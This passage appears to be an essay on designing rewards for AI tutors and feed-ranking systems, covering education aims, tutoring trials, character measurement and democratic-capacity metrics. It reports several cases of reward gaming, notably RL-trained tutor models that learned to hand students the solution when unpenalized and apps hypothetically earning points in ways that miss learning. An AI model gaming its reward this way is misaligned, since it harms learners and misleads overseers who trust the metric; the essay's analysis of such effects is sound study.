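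| Aim | Possible reward | A way to earn it and miss the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Maya's marks on a test she takes alone | Drill her on the question types in the test |
| Socialization | How often she sets out her reasoning as mathematicians do | Teach her stock phrases |
| Personal formation | How often she picks her own problems or disputes the app's advice | Make deliberate mistakes for her to dispute |
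| Growth, in Dewey's sense | Whether she still does mathematics by choice a year later | Hook her on the app's games |

The aims can also conflict. An app that makes every choice for Maya might raise her marks fastest but give her no practice in choosing. Biesta adds that a teacher can't produce personal formation as a planned result, because a teacher who decided beforehand what sort of person a pupil should become would be treating the pupil as an object. If he is right, designers can leave room for personal formation, but a system that tried to maximize it would undermine it. Nearly all tutoring systems reward qualification, which they usually measure with a test soon after the lesson.

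### Choosing the next exercise

Researchers have used sequential decision methods to order lessons since the early 1960s, before reinforcement learning had its name. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson used such a method to teach German vocabulary. His reward was one point for each word a learner would still know on a later test, so words remembered for a few minutes and then forgotten earned nothing.

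Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reviewed this work in "Where's the Reward?" (2019) and found 41 experiments with real learners. In 21 of them, a learned sequence beat every alternative. The methods did best with vocabulary, where one word hardly depends on another and psychologists have good models of forgetting. They never clearly beat the alternatives where topics build on one another, as they do in most of a school curriculum. Many of the successes were against weak alternatives, such as a random order. One system learned to shorten the time pupils spent on each problem, which a tutor can do by picking quick problems.

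Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, describe a system that learned while it taught. It chose among 12 activities in a short linear algebra course, then gave a six-question test that learners had also taken at the start. Added up over the course, its reward comes to

reward = 1 + questions newly correct − 0.2 × activities assigned

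The reward subtracts 0.2 points per activity to account for the learner's time. If a learner gets two more questions right after four activities, the system receives 1 + 2 − 0.8 = 2.2 points. If she gets three more right after ten activities, it receives 1 + 3 − 2 = 2.0, so it favors the shorter course, in which she learns less. This is sensible for busy adults. Dewey would probably object to penalizing every activity, since this gives no credit for a learner's wish to continue.

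The formula also ignores questions that a learner got right at first and wrong at the end. Bassen and colleagues did this to disregard lucky guesses and careless slips, but it means the system is not penalized if an activity confuses a learner about something she already knew.

The system cut the average number of activities from about ten for early learners to about four for later ones, with no fall in learning gains. Its learners improved more than those who did all 12 activities in a fixed order. They improved about as much as those who chose their own path, and a smaller share of them dropped out. All the learners were Amazon employees taking a voluntary course. The comparisons are rough because only 91 people enrolled in the fixed-order group and 66 in the self-directed group, against 1,830 in the system's.

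In a more recent trial, described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students at ten Taipei high schools to practise Python on either a fixed or a personalized sequence of problems. Both groups had the same chatbot. For the personalized group, an algorithm estimated each student's mastery, partly from the quality of their conversations with the chatbot and their number of serious attempts. It then simulated many possible sequences and used the most promising one to set the difficulty of the next problem.

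After five months, the 770 students in the analysis took a written exam without AI, and the personalized group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The algorithm did not use the exam to choose problems, so the exam was an independent check on its estimates of mastery. The gain seems to have come through greater engagement, though the researchers did not randomize engagement. The Hechinger Report notes that the students had volunteered for the course and that many were highly motivated, so less willing students might respond differently.

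### Better practice, worse exams

A designer who lacked such an exam might reward success during practice instead. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this can turn out. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with one of three kinds of help. One group had only the usual books and notes. The second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input to offer hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The trial covered four 90-minute sessions, PsyPost reports.

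Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than with books and notes, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the students later worked without AI, the GPT Base group's grades were 17% lower than those of students who had practiced with books and notes. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a crutch. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm.

A system that maximized practice grades would rank GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and books last. That ranking correctly places GPT Tutor, which gives hints, above GPT Base, but wrongly places GPT Base above books. This is an unusually direct case of Goodhart's law, because the help that raised practice grades also replaced the work by which students learn.

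AI help doesn't always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher on another a week later. Those who mostly had AI write for them handed in better essays, but had no advantage when they wrote without it a week later. The students chose how to use AI, so those who delegated the writing may have differed from the rest in other ways. A reward based on the first essay would still encourage a tutor to write it for the student.

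Counting completed work can mislead in the opposite direction. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports that, in a trial with more than 6,000 American middle-school students, those with AI support worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly. An AI tutor rewarded for the number of questions attempted would have learned to rush these students.

### The price of telling

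Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as tutors. A general-purpose chatbot usually answers the question, and these projects try to train that habit out. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, have the model tutor a simulated student, which is a second language model, through a mathematics problem. The student then attempts the same problem several times. Other models judge whether the tutor gave the answer away or was otherwise unhelpful. The reward for the whole conversation is

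reward = share of attempts correct − λ if any judge objects

The penalty λ is subtracted from the tutor's reward when it states the solution. If, for example, hints lead the student to the answer in 60% of attempts and stating the solution does so in 90%, hints earn 0.6 on average and stating the solution earns 0.9 − λ. The tutor therefore learns to give hints only if λ is above 0.3. The trained models behaved roughly this way.

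| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty tripled the habit the researchers wanted to remove. The student took its test with the conversation still in view, so it could copy an answer the tutor had stated. Much of the 36-point rise may therefore not reflect learning.

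Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. After the conversation, the simulated student attempts a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It can reread its own messages, but the program replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

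gain = (success after − success before) ÷ (1 − success before)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% gains 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, and so does one who goes from 80% to 90%. Each percentage point is therefore worth three times as much for the stronger student. This does no harm when a tutor has one simulated student, but a school that used this reward to divide a tutor's time among real pupils would be applying a welfare weight in favour of those already ahead.

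Macina and colleagues expected that hiding the tutor's words would remove the benefit of telling. It did, but the tutor kept telling because training now neither rewarded nor penalized it. They therefore replaced the reward with a fixed penalty whenever the tutor stated something false or handed over the solution. In a comparison using their smallest model, with a single training run for each version, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations without this rule and in 31% with it. The student's gain was nearly the same (0.23 without the rule and 0.25 with it).

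The rule is also softer than a true constraint, as Zhao's warning about penalties would suggest. The finished tutors still gave away the solution in 9% to 32% of conversations, depending on the model. These figures also depend on who is judging. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the untrained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave away the answer in 29% of conversations, while Macina and colleagues reported 93% for the same model. Macina and colleagues' later study also counts a tutor that leaves the student only a trivial last step, which may explain part of the difference.

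### Learning from pupils who never get discouraged

Simulated students let developers run thousands of lessons without taking up children's time. Macina and colleagues simulated students with a language model that makes real mistakes instead of pretending to be confused. But the model has no feelings, and its memory is nothing like a person's. After training, their largest tutor asked students to justify a step in 22% of its moves, up from 9%, but still offered encouragement in only about 2%. The tutor gets no reward for encouraging a simulated student that can't get discouraged, though encouragement might affect whether a real child uses the app again the next day.

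One remedy is to reward encouragement directly. The reward in *PEARL* (2026) includes emotional support and help with reflecting on one's own thinking, alongside accuracy and not giving answers away. A language model scores all of these from the conversation, so the tutor may learn to write sentences that sound supportive whether or not they help a student. Another remedy is to base the reward on a more realistic simulated student. In *StudentSim* (2026), researchers trained a simulator of how chess students respond to advice and used it to reward a tutor. Evaluators rated that tutor above one whose reward came from GPT-5.4 playing the student. The researchers present the result as a proof of concept.

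Simulated gains are also a weak guide to which tutor is better. In the tests by Macina and colleagues, every competent tutor produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29, and tutors that nearly always gave away the solution still produced gains of 0.13 or 0.14, apparently because the student learned from its own attempts.

Trials with real students are more informative, and some are encouraging. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a small trial, run by the developers themselves, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from Google's LearnLM model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains on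 material for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. Both trials tested finished tutors and did not use students' later results to train them, which would take far more students and much longer lessons.

### What virtue requires

Suppose the school also wants Maya to become honest. One evening the app displays the answer key by mistake, and she closes it without looking. A designer could record this as an honest act and reward the app for it.

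Aristotle would want to know more. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a settled character. Maya fails the first condition if she closed the key because she took it for an advertisement. She fails the second if she thought her teacher could see the screen, and the third if she was in an unusually good mood and would have copied the answers on any other night. The app would log the same click each time. Put as an argument:

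1. An act shows virtue only if it meets Aristotle's three conditions.
2. A tutoring system can observe only what pupils do, write and say.
3. Pupils who meet the conditions and pupils who don't can do, write and say the same things.
4. So a reward based on observed behaviour can't tell virtue from its imitation.

The philosopher Julia Driver does not accept the first premise. She defines a virtue as a character trait that reliably produces good consequences, whatever the person's motive. A school that only wanted pupils to stop cheating could accept this definition. But most people who want their children to be honest would be disappointed to learn that they were honest only because they feared getting caught.

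The second premise is true, but the record may cover several years and include Maya's own explanations of what she did.

That weakens the third premise, which is plausible for a single evening but much less so for several years. People with different motives behave differently once circumstances change. If Maya were afraid of her teacher, she would look at the key when she knew the teacher was away. Ghasemi and Crowley rely on this in their proposed test for artificial agents, which changes the incentives and checks how much of a trait remains. A teacher can also test Maya's knowledge by asking her what the key was, and watch her over a year to see whether her character is settled. Whether she acts for the sake of honesty is hardest to check, because a girl who is honest in order to admire herself might pass every test.

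The argument therefore shows only that no single act reveals virtue. A varied record of someone's actions does give real evidence of it, which is how people come to trust their friends. Such evidence is hard for an app to collect, because someone would have to set up temptations, and doing so can itself be a little dishonest, as when answer keys are left out to see which students look.

Even if a test measured Maya's conduct today perfectly, the app would earn the same reward however it got her to be honest. It could discuss with her why cheating is unfair to her classmates, give her a badge for each honest evening, or announce that it is recording her screen. If it earns points only for what she does that evening, it will use whichever method works fastest.

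### Habits and badges

Aristotle's view of moral education can also be used to defend the app, because he says that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building. Children first act well because adults praise or punish them. With practice and good company, they come to enjoy acting well, and later to understand why it is good. In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Myles Burnyeat stressed how much of this early training concerns what a child learns to enjoy. No child starts out meeting all three conditions, so badges might be a reasonable first step.

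This is a good reply if the badge eventually becomes unnecessary. But an app whose reward stops at the end of the course has no incentive to make the badge unnecessary. Designers could instead score the app only on what pupils do after the badges stop. The girl who reads five books a month for points and one a month afterwards would then earn the app credit for one book a month. If she had been reading two a month before she started using the app, it would have halved her reading.

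Experiments suggest that this can happen. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate for drawing. One to two weeks later, those children spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received no certificate and 18% for those who had received one as a surprise. The promise seems to have caused the difference, since the surprise certificate was identical. In 2008 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported a similar effect in toddlers. Those who had received a toy for helping an adult later helped less often than those who had received praise or nothing.

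In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments and found that expected prizes tended to reduce people's interest in activities they already enjoyed, and more so among children. Judy Cameron and colleagues disputed how general the effect is, and in 2001 reported that rewards increased interest in tasks people found dull. Few 14-year-olds enjoy factorizing equations to begin with, so Maya may have little interest to lose. The economist Roland Fryer paid second-graders in Dallas two dollars for each book they read. Their reading comprehension improved, and he found little sign that their interest in reading had suffered.

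So the effect of a badge depends on the child and the task. An app could identify which children respond badly, but only if it measures the effect after the badges have stopped.

### Questionnaires with something at stake

Schools usually measure character by asking about it. In "Measurement Matters" (2015), the psychologists Angela Duckworth and David Yeager identify different weaknesses in questionnaires, teachers' ratings and behavioural tasks. Pupils may misread a question or flatter themselves, and teachers see a child only in class. When pupils repeat a task meant to measure patience, their scores may reflect practice instead.

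Pupils answering questionnaires judge themselves by the people around them, so a school that raises its standards can lower its own scores. Suppose Maya does an hour of homework a night among classmates who do half an hour, and rates her diligence 4 out of 5. After a year at a stricter school she does 90 minutes, but her new classmates do two hours, and she rates herself 3. An app rewarded for raising this rating would wrongly learn that the stricter school had made her less diligent. Researchers found something close to this in Boston, where pupils at some demanding charter schools attended more and learned more but rated themselves lower on self-control and persistence.

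High stakes make the other weaknesses worse. A pupil can agree with "I finish whatever I begin" even if it is false, and a teacher whose school gains from high ratings has a reason to rate pupils generously. Duckworth and Yeager conclude that the existing measures can serve research and help teachers reflect on their practice, but nobody should use them to hold schools accountable. In 2016 Duckworth left a Californian project that planned to do so. Training an AI tutor on such measures raises the stakes further, because the system would learn to do whatever improves the ratings.

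### Is there a character to measure?

Some philosophers doubt that most people have the settled characters that Aristotle describes. They often cite a 1920s study in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated on one test often behaved honestly on another, and the average correlation between two kinds of test was only about 0.23. In a 1973 experiment, trainee priests were much less likely to stop and help a man slumped in a doorway if they were late. Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued from such findings that situations explain conduct better than broad traits like honesty do, a position known as *situationism*.

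One reply is statistical. If two single tests correlate at 0.23, then the averages of two sets of nine tests should correlate at

(9 × 0.23) ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 0.73

A child's average honesty is therefore fairly stable, even though the child's behavior on one evening with an answer key predicts little. Aristotelians also reply that virtue is rare and takes years to acquire, so a study of schoolchildren should find little of it. A third reply is that the children may have seen the situations differently from the researchers. A boy who would never steal from a friend may think it fair to keep a coin he found in a box.

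The first reply helps the designer most because it specifies how much evidence to collect. But an app rewarded when pupils act honestly can also use the situationists' findings. If pupils copy answers mostly after ten at night, the app may learn to set the homework earlier. The school should probably be grateful, because less copying is good for everyone's learning, but the earlier homework would leave Maya exactly as honest as before and only test her honesty less often.

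### Virtuous machines

Most research on virtue and reinforcement learning is about the machine's character rather than the student's. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) propose training AI agents in role-playing games with moral dilemmas. In one such game, the player is a border official who must choose between following orders, feeding a family and bending the rules for people in need. They argue that, unlike Aristotle's virtues, an artificial agent's needn't involve emotion or consciousness, and that they can be defined to suit the application. A rescue robot, for example, would be brave if it balanced caution and risk well.

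An honest and patient AI tutor is worth having, but its patience isn't evidence that its pupil, Maya, is patient. She might learn patience from the tutor or simply get used to the tutor being patient. Greene and colleagues list virtue among the goods that a reward in medicine, education or public policy might include. If they mean the pupil's virtue, a good score for the tutor's virtue wouldn't provide it.

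### A tutor that withdraws

Autonomy in learning begins with being able to work alone, and good tutors help less as their pupils improve. But in the system that Macina and colleagues trained, the share of moves that set independent work fell to 0.0%. Each training conversation covered one problem, so the reward did not capture the benefit of struggling alone, which comes several problems later.

Rewarding the tutor over a longer period would help only if the reward used the right measure. Suppose Maya solves 90% of problems with help and 50% without it. Each problem she works on alone raises her unaided success rate by three percentage points, and problems with help don't change it. Over ten problems, constant help produces 9 correct answers and leaves her unaided rate at 50%. Working alone produces about 6.4 correct answers and raises that rate to 80%. A tutor that maximized correct answers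 over the ten problems would still help every time. To favour independent work here, the reward has to come from a final test that she takes alone.

Rewarding the withdrawal of help itself would be easier to game. An app that scored a point whenever Maya asked for less help could earn points by becoming unhelpful. A company that sells monthly subscriptions also has a reason to prefer a tutor that its users never outgrow, whatever the researchers recommend.

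Working alone is only part of what Biesta means by personal formation, since Maya might solve every problem the app sets without ever choosing one herself. In Bassen and colleagues' study, learners who chose their own activities learned about as much as those whose activities the system chose, but more of them gave up. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Angel Chung defends a tutor that takes the lead, arguing that learners often don't know what to ask or where to push themselves. That is a good reason to guide a beginner, but it becomes weaker as she learns.

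Some designs also try to teach self-direction. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that AI can help students manage their own learning if it is not allowed to give answers and prompts them to reflect on their strategies. The study calls for longer follow-up, which any claim about independence needs.

A school could run its own check by switching the app off for a term and seeing what Maya does with her evenings. If she works through a book of puzzles, that is the outcome Dewey would want. If she does no mathematics, the app may have failed to interest her, or she may have decided for herself to spend the time on something else, such as the guitar.

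## Democratic capacity

Other people have more of a stake in whether Maya learns how her town makes decisions than in whether she gives up mathematics for the guitar, because in a few years she will help choose who governs them. Democratic capacity combines knowledge, skills, dispositions and opportunities. A designer who wants to reward it has to decide which of these to count, and theories of democracy differ on this.

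### What it takes to oppose a bus closure

Suppose Maya is 18 and the council wants to close her bus route. To oppose the closure, she needs *political knowledge*, such as which committee decides and when it meets. She has to be able to *reason with opponents*, which here means understanding and answering the argument that the money would do more good in care homes. She won't try unless she has a sense of *efficacy*, the belief that she can have an effect. *Tolerance* means accepting that people who favour the closure have the same right to speak, and may win. *Participation* means going to the meeting. None of this helps without the *opportunity* to use it, which includes a meeting open to the public and a way to get there in the evening.

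Minimal theories of democracy require the least of Maya. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter described democracy as a way of choosing rulers in which politicians compete for votes and citizens leave governing to the winners. He even disapproved of people bombarding their representatives with letters. On this view, Maya chiefly needs the tolerance to accept electoral defeat and enough knowledge to help vote out a bad council.

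Participatory theorists give most weight to taking part. In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), Carole Pateman argued that people become capable citizens by participating in decisions, at work as well as in politics, and that this increases their sense of efficacy. She could count Maya's evening at the meeting as a gain even if the route closed. Deliberative theorists such as Jürgen Habermas hold that a decision's legitimacy depends on a free exchange of reasons among the people it affects. They would give most weight to reasoning with opponents, and would see little value in a packed meeting where both sides shouted slogans.

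These aims can conflict. The political scientist Diana Mutz reported in *Hearing the Other Side* (2006) that Americans who discussed politics with people they disagreed with knew more about the reasons for opposing views and were more tolerant, but were less likely to take part in politics. Her evidence is correlational. If the relationship is causal, an app rewarded for getting Maya to meetings might do best by surrounding her with people who agree with her, while rewarding it for her conversations with opponents might make her less likely to vote.

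### The part that belongs to the group

Some democratic capacity doesn't appear in individual scores. If the council moves its meetings to Tuesday mornings, Maya and her neighbours know and believe what they did before, but fewer of them can take part.

A group can also be more or less competent than its members. Suppose 101 residents vote on which of two bus plans will save more money, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all rely on the same briefing, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time. An AI assistant that gave everyone the same, slightly better briefing could raise each resident's accuracy from 60% to 65% but lower the majority's from 98% to 65%. The fall would be smaller in practice because real voters are never fully independent. Even so, an average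 of individual test scores would show only the improvement.

Researchers can measure the group directly. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an online experiment, presented at a 2026 conference, on how content-ranking algorithms affect polarization and the accuracy of a group's beliefs. The researchers conclude that alternatives to engagement ranking can reduce polarization and improve accuracy.

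### Tests, efficacy scales and the Deliberative Reason Index

The largest measure of young people's democratic capacity is the International Civic and Citizenship Education Study (ICCS), which tests the civic knowledge and reasoning of pupils aged about 14. Its 2022 round covered roughly 82,000 pupils in 24 education systems. Scores are reported on a scale whose average the organizers set at 500 in 2009. Pupils also answer questionnaires about their attitudes, their trust in institutions and whether they expect to vote or campaign as adults.

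The test is a good measure of what pupils know, but they reason alone on paper, with nobody to challenge their arguments. Their expectations about voting are also a weak substitute for a record of whether they vote at 18. The measures don't always rise together, either. In the 2016 round, pupils with more civic knowledge were more likely to expect to vote, but tended to be less likely to expect to join a party or help a campaign.

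*Efficacy scales* go back to American election surveys of the 1950s. Researchers now distinguish *internal* efficacy, a person's confidence that she can understand politics and take part, from *external* efficacy, her belief that the government responds to people like her. Confidence can be mistaken, so an app could raise Maya's internal efficacy by praising poor arguments. External efficacy is harder to interpret because it depends on the government as well as on her. If the council ignores her well-argued petition, her score may fall because she has correctly learned that it is unresponsive. In a 2006 article on civic education programmes, Joseph Kahne and Joel Westheimer described how students who ran into real obstacles could lose some of their sense of efficacy. A reward based on efficacy would favour projects certain to succeed, such as planting flowers, over a challenge to the council's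 budget.

The Deliberative Reason Index comes closest to measuring reasoning with opponents. Simon Niemeyer, Francesco Veri, John Dryzek and André Bächtiger presented it in *How Deliberation Happens*. Members of a group rate considerations, such as "buses are essential for old people", and rank the policy options. For each pair of members, the researchers compare how far the two agree about the considerations with how far they agree about the options. The index is higher when these two levels of agreement are closer across all pairs.

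Suppose Ann's and Ben's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.7 before a discussion, but their rankings of the options correlate at −0.1. They hold similar views but want different things, perhaps because one of them has misunderstood what an option would do. If both correlations are 0.4 afterwards, the gap has fallen from 0.8 to zero and the index improves, even though Ann and Ben now agree less about the considerations. The index therefore doesn't simply reward consensus. Niemeyer and colleagues applied it to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in the great majority, and rose most where organizers had first helped participants form a working group.

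But the index measures only consistency. A group can score well even if its members share a false belief about the cost of buses, or if they all copy the most confident member, which makes all the group's correlations 1. The index also requires a long questionnaire before and after a meeting, so it is more practical for auditing a forum than for training a system that acts every few seconds.

### A survey scale becomes a feed ranking

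Social media companies decide every few seconds which posts to show, so designers need something they can score in each post. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from a set of eight survey measures that political scientists had developed. They cover dislike of the other party's supporters, called *partisan animosity*; support for undemocratic practices, partisan violence and undemocratic candidates; opposition to cooperation between parties; distrust of people in general; unwillingness to befriend opponents; and rejection of facts that favour the other side. The conversion had three steps:

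1. Two researchers turned each measure into rules for rating a post from 1 to 3. Since the survey assesses people, they had to ask instead how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers.
2. They rated 405 political Facebook posts and added up the eight ratings, so that each post had a total between 8 and 24.
3. They gave the same rules to the language model GPT-4. On 200 posts set aside for testing, its totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with theirs.

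A feed can then put the posts with the highest totals at the bottom. The totals include a rating for promoting undemocratic practices, the measure closest to democracy itself, but that rating depends on a post's tone as well as what it supports. A post gets a 3 only if it supports an undemocratic practice, calls the other party names and is emotional or exaggerated. It gets a 2 for name-calling or emotion alone. The rules contain no rating for a calm, polite post that urges a governor to ignore a court. GPT-4's agreement with the researchers on this measure was slightly worse than chance, partly because the researchers had given 99% of the test posts a 1, which left few examples of higher ratings.

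In the first experiment, 1,380 American partisans either read nothing or read one of six feeds. Each feed had 60 political posts, ranked or presented in a different way. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters, from 0 to 100 degrees. The table compares each group's animosity with that of the group who saw the posts ranked by engagement.

| What people saw | Difference in animosity (points) |
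|---|---|
| Antidemocratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 |
| Antidemocratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Antidemocratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Equal exposure to both sides | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

A second experiment, with 558 people, used GPT-4's ratings instead of the researchers' own and reduced animosity by about as much. Support for undemocratic practices did not change in the first experiment, and Jia and colleagues did not try to change it in the second.

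Showing the newest posts first worked as well as the democratic ranking, so most of the benefit may have come from no longer ranking posts by engagement. People who saw no feed had the lowest animosity, although the difference from the democratic ranking could be due to chance. Rewarding a system only for reducing animosity would favor hiding politics altogether, and Maya might never hear that the council was planning to close her route.

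### Reranking real feeds

A single visit to an artificial feed shows little about what happens on a platform people use every day. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in 2025, tested the same idea on X. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for the eight attitudes. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing. After three days without changes, one experiment moved these posts down the feed for a week, and a parallel experiment added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study in the summer of 2024.

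People who saw fewer polarizing posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals only just exclude zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. Piccardi and colleagues equate the improvement with about three years of the long-term rise in American animosity. People also felt less angry and sad while reading a feed with fewer polarizing posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

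The effect is small given that the downranking removed 91% of people's exposure to polarizing posts. Participants were also a selected group, because the researchers recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has since tested five algorithms for much longer, changing the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 presidential election. Researchers submitted designs, and experts helped choose which to run. Two of the algorithms moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and one of them also moved insults and outrage down. A third added posts that defied stereotypes of the parties. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value, and the fifth inserted news from 95 credible sources.

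Together, the algorithms reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy between the parties, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Even the algorithm that filled up to 15% of the feed with news did not significantly improve that knowledge, although it reduced hostility more than any other.

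After six months, the clearest changes were in how participants felt about others, while their knowledge had not measurably changed. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, which suggests that a company could adopt some of these rankings without losing much business. The effects might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, including on phones, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently. The effects might also be smaller in a quieter year, but the experiment can't settle either possibility.

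### Does less hostility mean more democratic attitudes?

All these feeds had their largest effect on partisan hostility, so their value for democracy depends on whether hostility is a good proxy for antidemocratic attitudes. The Strengthening Democracy Challenge allows a direct test. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) collected 252 ideas from academics and campaigners, then tested 25 of them on 32,059 American partisans. Each treatment was a short online exercise, such as a video or quiz.

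Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced partisan animosity, by up to 10.5 points out of 100. Far fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices or violence. Voelkel and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the treatments' effects on animosity and their effects on each of the other attitudes. A correlation of 1 would mean that a treatment's effect on animosity perfectly predicted its effect on the other attitude.

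| Attitude | Treatments that reduced it | Correlation with the effect on animosity |
|---|---|---|
| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 of 25 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 of 25 | −0.02 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 6 of 25 | 0.56 |
| Distrust of people in general | 11 of 25 | 0.73 |

Academics had forecast correlations of 0.46 for both undemocratic practices and violence. With only 25 treatments, the estimates are rough. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to 0.59, so the forecast for undemocratic practices could still be right. The result for violence is harder to reconcile with the forecast.

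Rewarding reductions in animosity can be dangerous, as one treatment shows. It told people that the news media stir up division for profit and that most Americans are tired of it. This cut animosity by 10.2 points but increased support for undemocratic practices. A system that picked treatments by how much they reduced animosity would rank this one second out of 25.

A video about the collapse of democracy in other countries reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. A designer who corrected the first mistake by rewarding opposition to undemocratic practices could therefore favor an intervention that increases support for violence.

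The treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices was telling people how few of their opponents supported such practices. It cut people's own support by 5.8 points and their support for violence by 1.6. This is encouraging for designers because accurate beliefs about opponents are a form of political knowledge and are easier to check than goodwill. But such effects fade quickly. Two weeks later, the estimated effects on support for undemocratic practices were only 7% of their original size, compared with 32% for animosity. A feed could repeat the information, though nobody has shown that repetition would make the change last.

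Partisan animosity has some value as a proxy. The correlation of 0.56 for undemocratic candidates matters because voters can stop such candidates from taking office. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that dislike of the other party makes people reluctant to punish their own candidate if that would help the opponents win. But the two treatments that most reduced support for undemocratic candidates reduced it more than their effects on animosity would predict, so even here reducing animosity was not the best method.

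Less hostility is not always an improvement either. Tech Policy Press' *Challenge Yields Experimental Interventions to Strengthen U.S. Democracy* points out that people naturally resent a group that wants to take away their right to vote. A system that lowered their resentment would leave the threat in place and might make them less likely to resist it. But the article acknowledges that calmer relations could give a country time to address its deeper conflicts.

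### The Habermas Machine

Ranking can also be used to improve the quality of a discussion. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) reports that moving constructive and curious comments up the page made the discussion seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting to readers. These perceptions are closer to deliberation than a thermometer rating is, but they don't measure whether readers can take part in a discussion themselves.

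The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, writes a statement for a group to agree on. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in the 2024 *Science* paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several possible group statements. A second, the reward model, predicts from each person's written opinion how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members criticize the winning draft, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

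In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together afterwards. The statements also gave weight to minority criticisms instead of repeating the majority's view. This is good evidence that the system can write text that people with different opinions will endorse, and endorsement is what its reward model predicts.

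Agreement is weaker evidence of democratic capacity, because people can agree without reasoning well. Suppose two members of a group of five want a cap on rents, two oppose it and one is undecided. The statement "Housing should be affordable and landlords should be treated fairly" could beat both a call for the cap and a rejection of it by three votes to two. Everyone might sign it without learning anything about rents. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false claim.

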